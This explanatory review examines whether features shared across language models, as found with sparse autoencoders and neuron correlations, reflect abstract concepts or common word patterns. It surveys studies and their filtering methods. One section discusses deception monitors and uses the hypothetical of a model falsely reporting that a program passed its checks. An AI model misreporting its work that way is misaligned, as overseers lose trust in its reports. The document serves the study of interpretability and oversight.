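# Do the features shared across language models include abstract concepts, or only common word patterns?

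## What it means for models to share an abstract feature

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. The numbers inside it start out random, and training adjusts them over very large amounts of text until the predictions are good. Two models from different teams therefore end up with quite different numbers, but researchers still find parts that respond to the same things. For example, two models may each have a unit that is active on French text, although nobody designed either unit. Such a part is called a feature, which is a direction or unit inside a model whose activity tracks some property of the text or of the model's own state. Universality is the claim that separately trained models develop the same features, or corresponding ones.

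It is less clear which features match. The word "lie" appears many times in every model's training data, so a feature for that word could easily appear in all of them. A shared feature for lying itself, active whenever a speaker asserts something they know to be false, would be a much stronger finding. It would also be more useful, because people who monitor AI systems want to catch deception however it is worded.

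### Tokens, hidden states and features

A model splits its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so the vector for "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and hidden states of 2,304 numbers. Early layers mostly process the tokens themselves and late layers prepare the choice of the next token, so searches for abstract features tend to focus on the middle layers.

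Researchers most often treat a feature as a direction in the space of hidden states. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. The feature's activity on a token is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. A neuron is simpler, a single unit of the network that outputs one number, and it was the natural first candidate for a feature. But *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

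The explanation that became widely accepted was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. This is possible because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions n, even though only n directions can be exactly at right angles. The small overlap between two features' directions does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together.

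If features lie across neurons, a researcher needs some way to pull them apart. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite hidden states as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes a hidden state x and computes an activity for every feature in the dictionary, as a weighted sum with any negative result set to zero. Its decoder holds one direction per feature and adds the directions up again, each multiplied by its activity:

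x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the hidden state x, b is a constant vector, fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and F is the number of features in the dictionary. Training penalises the squared distance between x and x̂. It also penalises the total activity of the features, which pushes almost all of them to zero on any one token. The researcher chooses the weight of this sparsity penalty.

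Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated over ten million tokens. A dictionary is therefore only an approximate inventory of a model's features, and a concept missing from it may still be present in the model.

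Some researchers now doubt that a dictionary was needed to find interpretable features. Cammarata, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the original evidence for superposition, some of it from *Zoom In*, was misread. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative activity of a neuron, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Other studies have reached compatible results with different methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons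 as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one Qwen model and prediction loss rose by 2.9%, though they also report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. It found that the number of neurons needed per token increases with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest.

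The dispute is unresolved. It matters much more for deciding which units to compare between models than for deciding whether shared features are concepts or word patterns, because a neuron with a single clear function may detect a word.

### Three strengths of universality

*Zoom In* introduced the universality hypothesis in its present form as the last of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them.) Olah and colleagues had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four families of image networks, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also described a problem that has persisted since. Different features can be highly correlated, as a detector for fur texture and a detector for the body of a dog will be on ordinary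 photographs.

Later work has split the hypothesis into stronger and weaker versions. In the strongest, individual features recur one by one, so a given unit in one model has a counterpart in another that is active on the same inputs. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this version in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, using the axes of the hidden state (its individual numbers) as the units. They ran 627 sentences through 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters, matched each axis of one model to the most correlated axis of another, and measured the correlation on sentences not used for the matching. Then they rotated one model's axes at random, which preserves the distances between hidden states, and repeated the matching. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. The correlation dropped in all 12 pairs,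 so the models do share individual axes to some extent. But more than nine tenths of the measured agreement remained after the rotation, and the original axes matched much less well than the best rotation the researchers could find.

Under a weaker definition, two models share features if the features of one correspond to those of the other after a rotation or some other linear map. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compare this to two people who label the corners of a right triangle differently and list them in a different order. Once the corners are matched, the relations among them agree. The paper calls two features "correlated" if they are highly active on the same tokens, and "analogous" if they also sit in spaces with significantly similar geometry. It does not claim to have found the "true"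 features that models might be converging on. This kind of universality would still be enough for many purposes. If a linear correspondence exists, one can fit an alignment map, a function that carries hidden states of one model into the space of another, and use it to transfer directions as well.

In the weakest version, which doesn't involve features, two models only have to agree on which inputs are alike. Researchers test this by measuring how close every input in a set is to every other within each model, then comparing the two sets of distances to get a score called representational similarity. Research on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that models converge on a common picture of the world as they improve, mostly relies on scores of this kind. For example, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) counts how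 many of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. It proves, under assumptions about sparse and nearly perpendicular features, that strong models can share such neighbourhoods even when their larger geometry differs.

The last two versions are closely related. If two models agreed exactly on every distance, a rotation, perhaps with a shift and a reflection, would map one set of points onto the other. The two versions can still give different results because measured agreement is always partial, and a score based on near neighbours can be high even when no single linear map fits well.

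Even the strictest definition of a shared feature leaves open what the feature represents. Two models could meet it with perfectly matching units that respond to the word "lie" rather than to the concept of lying. Similarly, units that seem to detect dogs in both models might detect only fur.

### Words and meanings

A lexical feature's activity can be predicted from which words or tokens are present, while an abstract feature's activity depends on what the text means. Telling them apart requires one test that rewords a text without changing its meaning and another that uses the same words with a different meaning. An abstract feature responds similarly to both texts in the first test and differently in the second.

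Three sentences show how a feature for a word differs from a feature for a concept: "Mara burned the ledger, then told the auditor it had gone missing in the move," "The tools lie in the shed where we left them," and "Tom told the visitors that the museum closed at five, having misread the sign." A feature for the word "lie" fires only on the sentence about the tools, while a feature for lying fires only on the one about Mara. A feature for false statements fires on the sentences about Mara and Tom, so distinguishing it from a feature for lying requires an example like Tom's, where someone says something false by mistake.

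Both halves of the test are necessary, and a careless version of either is easy to pass. Replacing "lied" with "fibbed" is a poor paraphrase because a lexical feature may cover a whole list of related words. Translation is a better test. Templeton and colleagues found many features that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, which is hard to explain by spelling. But such a feature could still be a multilingual list of keywords, and only the other half of the test would reveal this. The boundary between lexical and abstract features is also not always sharp. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" during training, and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain either sequence of letters.

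Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied the test to features for reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 SAE features whose activity differed most between worked-out reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination, became more active by a non-negligible amount, although no reasoning was present. They analysed 248 of the remaining features. The language model Gemini 3 Pro had up to ten rounds to write passages without reasoning that would activate a feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that would leave it almost inactive. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such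 as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The token insertions are more informative. An adversary with ten attempts can probably find exceptions even to a feature that tracks its concept fairly well in everyday text, so the result of zero rules out little more than a one-to-one match between a tested feature and the concept. Ma and colleagues note that the information could be spread over many features.

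They also give a reason to expect such results from sparse autoencoders. Suppose reasoning adds a fixed cue to the hidden state, such as the token "wait", along with a varied remainder spread over a hundred directions because the same reasoning can take many forms. The sparsity penalty removes any contribution below a threshold. If the cue and the remainder each have total size 1, each of the hundred directions contributes about 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the cue is reduced to 0.8, while at most about 5% of the remainder's squared size is kept. This calculation assumes a perfect dictionary, and trained SAEs may behave differently. But if it is roughly right, comparing two models' dictionaries will overstate the lexical part of what the models share.

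Word frequencies also skew the evidence toward common words. In English, as in other languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed the law exactly, the 100 most common words would make up about 46% of running text, and the 10,000th most common would appear about nine times per million words. An average over running text therefore largely reflects words like "the" and "of". Models also have far fewer examples of rare words to learn from, and Bangachev and colleagues find that models agree less about them.

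### Deception in the text and deception by the model

A feature can pass both halves of the test and still be the wrong one for safety. When a model reads a novel in which a character deceives a friend, a feature for deception should be active, but this doesn't show whether the model itself is deceiving anyone. If a model falsely reports that a program passed its checks, the text may look entirely honest. Whether the model deceived anyone depends on how its statement relates to what it internally represents as true and to what it is trying to achieve.

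Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking, but they warn against reading much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Identifying a lie in a story also takes different evidence from identifying deception by a model. A person can label a story as containing a lie by reading it, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need of model behaviour that can be confidently labelled deceptive or honest. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch all deception because, as Anthropic points out on its Alignment Science Blog, it scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

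If two models share a feature for deception described in text, that is weak evidence that they share one for their own deception. Both models learned from human writing, which contains many descriptions of lying. What each model does when it misleads a user may depend more on later training, which differs between developers.

### What each answer predicts

We should expect different results if models share abstract concepts than if they share only common word patterns. A probe here is a simple classifier, usually a single direction, that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. A template is a sentence frame that a test dataset reuses with different words filled in.

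| Test | If the shared features are mostly lexical | If they include abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Matched features go quiet in both models once the usual words are gone | Matched features stay active in both |
| Rare concepts | Agreement depends on how common the word is | A concept matches under its rare names as well as its common ones, with some loss |
| Unseen templates | A probe trained on one template falls towards guessing on another | The probe keeps most of its accuracy |
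| Transfer between models | A transferred probe works where the familiar words occur and fails elsewhere | It also works on reworded text in the new model |

Some of these tests distinguish abstract concepts from word patterns better than others. If a probe transfers successfully on the kind of text it was trained on, the shared feature could be either, because an alignment map can carry a keyword detector as easily as anything else. Rare concepts are also hard to interpret, because we would expect some loss of agreement in both cases, with only its size and pattern differing. The answer may also vary between concepts.

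Whether models share abstract features matters in practice because it affects whether safety monitors can be reused. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, observe that probes, SAEs and steering directions (vectors added to hidden states to change what a model does) all need a dictionary or labelled examples. A new model has new hidden states. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and use it on every model. If it mostly failed, they expected that researchers would have to study a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

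A monitor that transfers between models would save only a modest amount of work if it detects a property of text, since an engineer can run the same labelled sentences through the new model and fit a new probe. Labels for a model's conduct can't be reused this way, because a false statement that was a lie from one model may be an honest mistake from another. Transfer would therefore be most useful for detecting a model's own deception. A lexical feature could also do the most damage there, because the monitor would flag the liar in the novel but miss the false report about the checks.

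## Pairing features between two models

Before researchers can test whether a shared feature follows words or meaning, they have to match the features of one model to those of the other. They usually do this by comparing when the features are active. Features can't be matched by number, because a dictionary lists them in arbitrary order. Comparing their directions doesn't help either, because the two models have separate spaces of hidden states, often with different numbers of dimensions.

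### Correlating activity token by token

They run the same text through both models and record the activity of every feature on every token. Then they correlate each feature in model A with each feature in model B. If aᵢ(t) is the activity of A's feature i on token t, and bⱼ(t) is the activity of B's feature j on the same token, the Pearson correlation between them is

rᵢⱼ = Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)(bⱼ(t) − b̄ⱼ) / √[ Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)² · Σₜ (bⱼ(t) − b̄ⱼ)² ]

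where āᵢ and b̄ⱼ are the average activities over the whole text. The correlation is 1 if the two features always rise and fall together in proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The partner of feature i is whichever feature j gives the highest value. Several features in A can have the same best partner in B. Researchers either accept this or keep only one-to-one pairs, and they usually apply further filters to remove pairs that look meaningless.

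SAE features are inactive on nearly all tokens, so the correlation depends mainly on whether two features are active on the same ones. Suppose a feature is either on or off. If A's feature is on for m tokens, B's for n, and both together for k, the correlation is close to k/√(mn) when all three numbers are tiny compared with the length of the text. Two detectors for the word "lie" that are on for the same 100 tokens correlate perfectly. But suppose each model has a feature for lying that is on for one token in each of the same 100 deceptive passages, at the verb in one model and at the end of the sentence in the other. The two features are never on together, so their correlation is about 0 even though they detect the same thing. If each were on for a random half of the tokens in every passage, the correlation would be about 0.5.

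Pairing features by correlating their activations token by token favours lexical features, because the word itself determines where they are active. An abstract feature can be active anywhere in a passage that expresses the concept, so its counterpart in another model may be active on different tokens.

The calculation also needs the two models' tokens to line up, so most studies use models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and another reads it as "198" and "9", they have no common token t to compare. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) aligned the tokens of four models with four different tokenizers, so a shared tokenizer is now mostly a convenience. Its alignment program goes through all four lists of tokens together. Where the tokens differ, it keeps extending the shortest stretch of text until all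 four stretches match, then takes each model's hidden state at the last token of its stretch. It rarely had to do this on English web text, where 93% of about 4 million stretches were a single token in every model.

### An early study with sparse autoencoders

Lan and colleagues compared four main pairs of models: Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m (two small research models), Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-2B with the larger Gemma-2-9B, and Llama 3-8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1-8B. Both models in each pair come from the same developer, which makes agreement more likely. They used existing dictionaries of 32,768 features for the Pythia models and 16,384 for the Gemma models. For these models, they compared almost every available layer in one model with every available layer in the other.

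The researchers ran 30,000 tokens of web text through the Pythia models and 22,500 through the Gemma models. These samples are small, so a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would appear only two or three times. After pairing each feature with its best partner, the researchers dropped pairs that were active mainly on punctuation and similar tokens, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs that were not one-to-one. Usually 10% to 30% of the pairs remained, typically about 20%. For layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, 4,214 of 16,384 pairs passed the token filter, and 3,553 of those were one-to-one. In the Llama comparison, which used 10,000 tokens and one layer, 7% remained. The similarity scores apply only to the remaining pairs, not to the dictionaries as a whole.

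Pairing shows only that two features are active at similar times. To test whether paired features are also arranged in similar ways, Lan and colleagues treated each feature's decoder direction as a point. They put the directions from model A in the rows of a matrix X and their partners from model B in the same rows of a matrix Y, then compared the matrices with two measures.

The measure that gave the higher scores was singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It begins by finding the directions along which the points in each model vary most and discarding the rest, which it treats as noise. It then looks for a weighted sum of the coordinates in X and a weighted sum of the coordinates in Y that agree as closely as possible across the pairs:

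ρ₁ = the maximum, over all weights u and v, of corr(Xu, Yv)

It repeats the search, each time for weighted sums that are uncorrelated with those it has already found. The score is the average of the resulting correlations.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two models without such a search, here using features instead of inputs. It measures the distance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ between every two features in model A, then computes the rank correlation between these distances and the distances between the corresponding features in model B.

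Lan and colleagues single out the result for layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, where SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. When they paired the features at random, the averages over ten shuffles were 0.009 and 0.0004. Both measures therefore detect real structure in the pairing, but the SVCCA score suggests a much stronger match than the RSA score does.

The gap arises mostly because stretching one model's space doesn't change the SVCCA score but can change the other measure. Rotating the space changes neither. Suppose four features sit at the corners of a rectangle 1 unit wide and 2 units tall, and their partners form a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units tall. SVCCA gives a perfect score of 1 because stretching one rectangle produces the other. But each feature's nearest neighbour is beside it in the first rectangle and above or below it in the second, so the rank correlation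 between the two lists of distances is only 0.5.

A high RSA score is even harder to get in a high-dimensional space, where directions tend to be nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions of length 1 are all about 1.41 apart, so the ranking of their distances depends on small differences that noise can easily change. SVCCA can instead score too high, because it fits its weights to the data and so can find some agreement by chance, especially when there are few pairs.

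An SVCCA score of 0.70 suggests that a linear transformation could map much of the main arrangement of matched features from one Gemma model to the other, but the low RSA score means that detailed relations between features are much less alike. SVCCA scores can also depend heavily on which feature pairs are included. For one pair of Pythia layers, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.35 when Lan and colleagues removed feature pairs that were not one-to-one. Feature pairs with a fairly high average correlation of about 0.6 could still give an SVCCA score near 0.03.

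They also ran a control to check whether the similarity came from the text rather than from anything the models had learned. They trained one dictionary on Pythia-70m and another on a copy of the model with random weights in every layer after the token embeddings. Only about 1% of pairs survived the filters, and both similarity scores were very low. The low survival rate is weaker evidence than the low scores, because only about 2% to 4% of pairs survived when they trained their own dictionaries on normal models. The control is good evidence that the similarity depends on training, but it doesn't show what kind of features training produced, because a model has to learn how words relate to one another as well as anything more abstract.

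### How the filters select for words

Middle layers, where researchers usually look for abstract features, had the highest scores. However, the scores included only features that had passed the filters.

The first filter removed a feature if any of its five strongest examples fell on a new line, a space, a full stop, a comma, an exclamation mark, a question mark, a hyphen or a padding token. Lan and colleagues call these "non-concept features". In a comparison of two dictionaries for the same tiny model trained on children's stories, removing features for full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens instead left it at 0.73.

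Their explanation for this implies that the filter may discard some features that represent the content of a sentence and not its punctuation. Hidden states collect information from earlier tokens, so a feature that is active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" might be responding to names, and one that is active on the same mark in "that cat ate!" might be responding to food. Pairing the two would be a mistake, and dropping them avoids it. But a feature for falsehood could plausibly be dropped too, because whether a statement is false may depend on its last word, and a model could represent the answer at the full stop that follows.

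A pair also had to share at least one word among the five tokens on which each feature was most active. For example, a feature for deception might have the top tokens "lied", "fooled", "pretended", "forged" and "denied" in one model and "misled", "bluffed", "conned", "tricked" and "faked" in another. The filter would discard this pair, while a pair of detectors for the word "lied" would pass easily. An abstract feature can still pass if it and its partner happen to share a top token. But the filter requires every matched pair to have a word in common, so the shared words are not evidence about the models.

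Keyword selection had an even stronger effect on the groups that Lan and colleagues call semantic subspaces. They asked GPT-4 for lists of single-token words related to each concept, removed ambiguous words by hand, and then collected the matched features that had one of the remaining words among their top five tokens. These are the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m:

| Concept group | Matched features | SVCCA, paired | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA, paired |
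|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The "Emotions" group has the highest SVCCA score in the table and sounds the most abstract. However, Lan and colleagues list the words behind its 24 features. In Pythia-70m, the most common are "free" and "pain", with four features each, followed by "smile" with three. In Pythia-160m, "free" is the most common, with five. In web text, "free" rarely refers to an emotion and more often describes software, shipping or speech. Lan and colleagues note that a feature may do more than recognise the keyword that brought it into the group, but their method doesn't test for this.

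A set of single-word detectors could also produce the score of 0.83. Language models learn that "love" and "hate" appear in similar sentences and that "calm" and "pain" appear in different ones, so two models may well arrange their detectors for these words in similar ways. The models would then represent the meanings of individual words similarly, but all 24 detectors could still fail to activate on a paragraph about grief that used none of the listed words, and the score would be the same. The RSA scores for these two layers fit this explanation, since the highest, 0.76, is for the names of the months, which are as close to a plain word list as any group in the study.

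Lan and colleagues compared each group with shuffled pairings of the same features and with randomly selected features, and the groups passed nearly all of these tests. The exception they report is countries in the Gemma models, with a p-value of 0.07. However, they did not compare the 24 emotion features with 24 well-matched features that are unrelated to one another, which they suggest as future work. Without that comparison, we can't say whether the concept makes the group similar or whether any small set of well-matched features would score about as highly.

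In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their best scores were slightly higher, at 0.73 for SVCCA and 0.22 for RSA, and again came from the middle layers. They tried to go beyond single words by joining keywords from two lists into phrases such as "happy child". For phrases that combined emotions and time, SVCCA reached 0.53, against 0.02 for shuffled pairs. This still tests only pairs of keywords, and they didn't report how match quality varied with the abstractness of the features.

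Son and colleagues also merged whole groups of concepts. Emotions with time scored 0.62 and nature with people 0.63, but countries with people scored only 0.03, below the shuffled average of 0.13. They suggest that models are unlikely to associate countries with people during training. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because features that match within each group should still match when the groups are combined. The low score also came from a different pair of layers than the two high ones, so the difference may be due more to the layers than to the concepts.

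### Which features match best

Researchers paired single neurons before they had dictionaries to compare. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point and training order, and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens. From each neuron's best correlation with another model, they subtracted its best correlation after approximately rotating that model's neurons at random. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this standard in the medium-sized GPT-2, compared with about 4% in the small one.

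The most common type of universal neuron responded to a single word or part of a word. Some of these responded to individual letters, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own universal neuron. Other neurons responded to the previous token, to the position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals. Many others were semantic, including some for medical text and some for places in Canada, Japan or Latin America.

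Gurnee and colleagues did not report how well each type of neuron matched, and their classification probably overstates the lexical share. They sorted neurons with several hundred automated tests, and a test for capital letters is much easier to write than one for a topic. They acknowledge that this left many interpretable neurons unclassified. A follow-up with five newly trained GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints and that removing them made predictions significantly worse. Universal neurons in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output, which the study attributes to low-level information.

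In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) examined how match quality varies with a feature's complexity. They compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer like nearly all well-known language models, with Mamba-130M. A Transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens, while Mamba instead updates a running summary as it reads. The two models share a tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on each layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they then searched the nearly 590,000 features across all 24 Mamba layers for the best match.

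The average best correlation was 0.681, far above the level for random dictionaries. More than half of the Pythia features had a partner above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Larger versions of both models, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched better, at 0.792. For comparison, the average was 0.725 between Pythia and a second Pythia with a different random start, and 0.806 between two sets of dictionaries for the same Pythia. The same-model average is well below 1 because training a dictionary twice gives somewhat different features.

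Wang and colleagues found that pairs with a correlation near 1 were typically very simple features that responded to individual tokens, such as a particular word, prefix, letter, digit or punctuation mark. Most pairs of more complex features scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Below about 0.2, most features had no identifiable pattern. One of the weaker pairs they show consists of a Pythia feature for particular kinds of intellectual works and a Mamba feature for long words related to books, videos and events. The themes overlap, but different examples activate each feature most strongly.

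To check this impression on more features, they gave GPT-4o the ten strongest examples for each feature and asked it to rate the feature's complexity. A feature for an opening bracket would score 1, a feature for mentions of dogs in several languages or spellings would score 2, and a feature for return statements in code would score 4. Correlations fell as the ratings rose, both between Pythia and Mamba and between the two Pythia models.

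The ratings are only a rough guide to abstraction. GPT-4o's scores explained 29% of the variation in human experts' scores on the 64 features that both rated. The published prompt includes a fifth level, with "feelings of togetherness" as its example, but the reported results stop at 4, so the breakdown omits the kind of feature that matters most for detecting deception. The ratings also measure complexity, which is not quite the same as abstraction, because a feature for twenty unrelated phrases would be complex but represent only wording.

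Complex features may match less well because models share fewer of them, or because correlation underrates the ones they share. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since two features with the same theme can be most active on different examples of it. The comparison between the two Pythia models gives this some support. For more than 60% of Pythia features, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the second Pythia, so changing the architecture had little further effect on most features. But neither comparison shows how many of the middling matches pair features with the same meaning. A correlation of 0.4 could come from two features for deception that are most active on different tokens, or from one for deception and another for crime that are active in many of the same news stories.

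### Newer work with shared dictionaries

Some work from 2026 replaces pairing with a single dictionary for several models, so that each feature has a counterpart in every model from the start. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained such a dictionary in a space shared by several models. For each of 590 candidate features, it compared the lists of inputs that activated the feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap between two lists was 57%, measured as the inputs on both lists out of all inputs on either. The study drew its examples of interpretable features from those with high overlap, so the examples can't show what a typical shared feature represents. It also doesn't break down the 590 features by how abstract they are.

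Ognev and colleagues studied four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. When they trained a separate dictionary for each model and paired the features in the usual way, the median best correlation was about 0.44. It was 0.77 for two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen model. With a single dictionary for all four models, the median correlation for a shared feature was 0.785, but this figure is not directly comparable because the training procedure rewards agreement between models.

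The shared features in this study are mostly not detectors for single words. For the median feature, the most common token accounted for only 12% of the 50 positions where the feature was most active, and fewer than 2% of features qualified as single-token detectors. This is the best evidence among these studies that matching features can represent more than a list of common tokens, but it doesn't show that they are abstract. A feature for a family of related words would also be active on many different tokens. So would a feature that predicts a particular next word, and the hidden states came from about 85% of the way through each model, where much of the computation prepares the next token.

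Ognev and colleagues also divided the results by token type. Each model could use 128 features per token, and on average all four models used about 59 of the same ones. This number stayed between 52 and 60 for common and rare tokens and across all classes of content, so agreement on this measure is not limited to frequent words. But the breakdown doesn't show which kinds of features the models share. A rare technical term could activate the same spelling, topic and grammar features in all four models even if they share no features for more abstract concepts.

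The researchers say that the usual method, browsing the strongest activations, favours frequent, lexical features. They therefore looked for abstract features directly, starting from 13 families of concepts that earlier interpretability studies had reported and writing eight matched pairs of texts for each. A feature passed only if it distinguished the texts in the right direction in all four models and its strongest activations on new text also fitted the concept. Most candidates failed, some because they followed a related topic and not the concept itself.

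The paper illustrates six features that passed, including one for evaluation that works in two languages. Together, the six cover both the positive and negative ends of a scale from good to bad. After fixing the dictionary, Ognev and colleagues added two more models, and all six features activated in similar contexts in both. A bilingual list of favourable words could explain some of this, and the paper reports only the successes, so we can't use it to estimate how common such features are. Still, a search that starts with a concept and requires every model to pass can find candidates that would probably rank well below the detectors for commas and capital letters if pairs were ranked by correlation.

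## Separating differences between models from differences between dictionaries

When a feature in one model has no partner in another, the second model may lack that feature, or its dictionary may have missed it. Correlating activity token by token can't tell these cases apart, because it compares the dictionaries and not the models. Training two dictionaries on the same model can show how much the dictionaries contribute, because any disagreement must then come from them.

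### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order. They changed only the random seed, which sets each dictionary's starting weights. The dictionaries' directions lie in the same space, so they can be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

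The researchers paired the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 30% of features were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a dictionary of about 32,000 for Pythia-160M. The share fell as the dictionary grew and as more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activities on each token and set the rest to zero, agreed less than SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement, but they used smaller dictionaries trained with such a penalty.

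Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One run on Pythia produced a feature for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. The feature paired with it from the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

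Rarely active features were the most likely to have no counterpart, but many unmatched features were active more often than features found in every run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail from 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each, all trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. It defines a feature as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%.

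The unstable features mostly weren't abstract. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. Typical unstable features responded to "Tro" at the start of a word, while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or to words about peace and calm. Seed instability therefore removes many rare spelling patterns from a comparison. The remaining features aren't necessarily abstract, since a feature for words about peace may only respond to a list of words.

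Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span nearly the same subspace. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different axes, so the axes may not match even though both dictionaries cover the plane. The researchers reproduced this effect with artificial data but don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. Where it applies, matching features one by one understates how much two dictionaries agree. Probes and alignment maps fitted directly to hidden states avoid this problem because they don't need a dictionary.

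### Using same-model agreement as a ceiling

If two dictionaries for the same model share only 30% of their features, even two identical models would score about 30%. A study that matches 25% of the features of two different models should then be judged against 30% rather than 100%. Its result is 25/30, or about 83% of the most its method could have shown.

Let s be the share of model A's features that model B also has, and let r be the chance that a second dictionary finds a feature when the model has it. Under simple assumptions, the expected match rate is s × r, so dividing the match rate by r gives s. With a match rate of 0.25 and r = 0.30, s is about 0.83.

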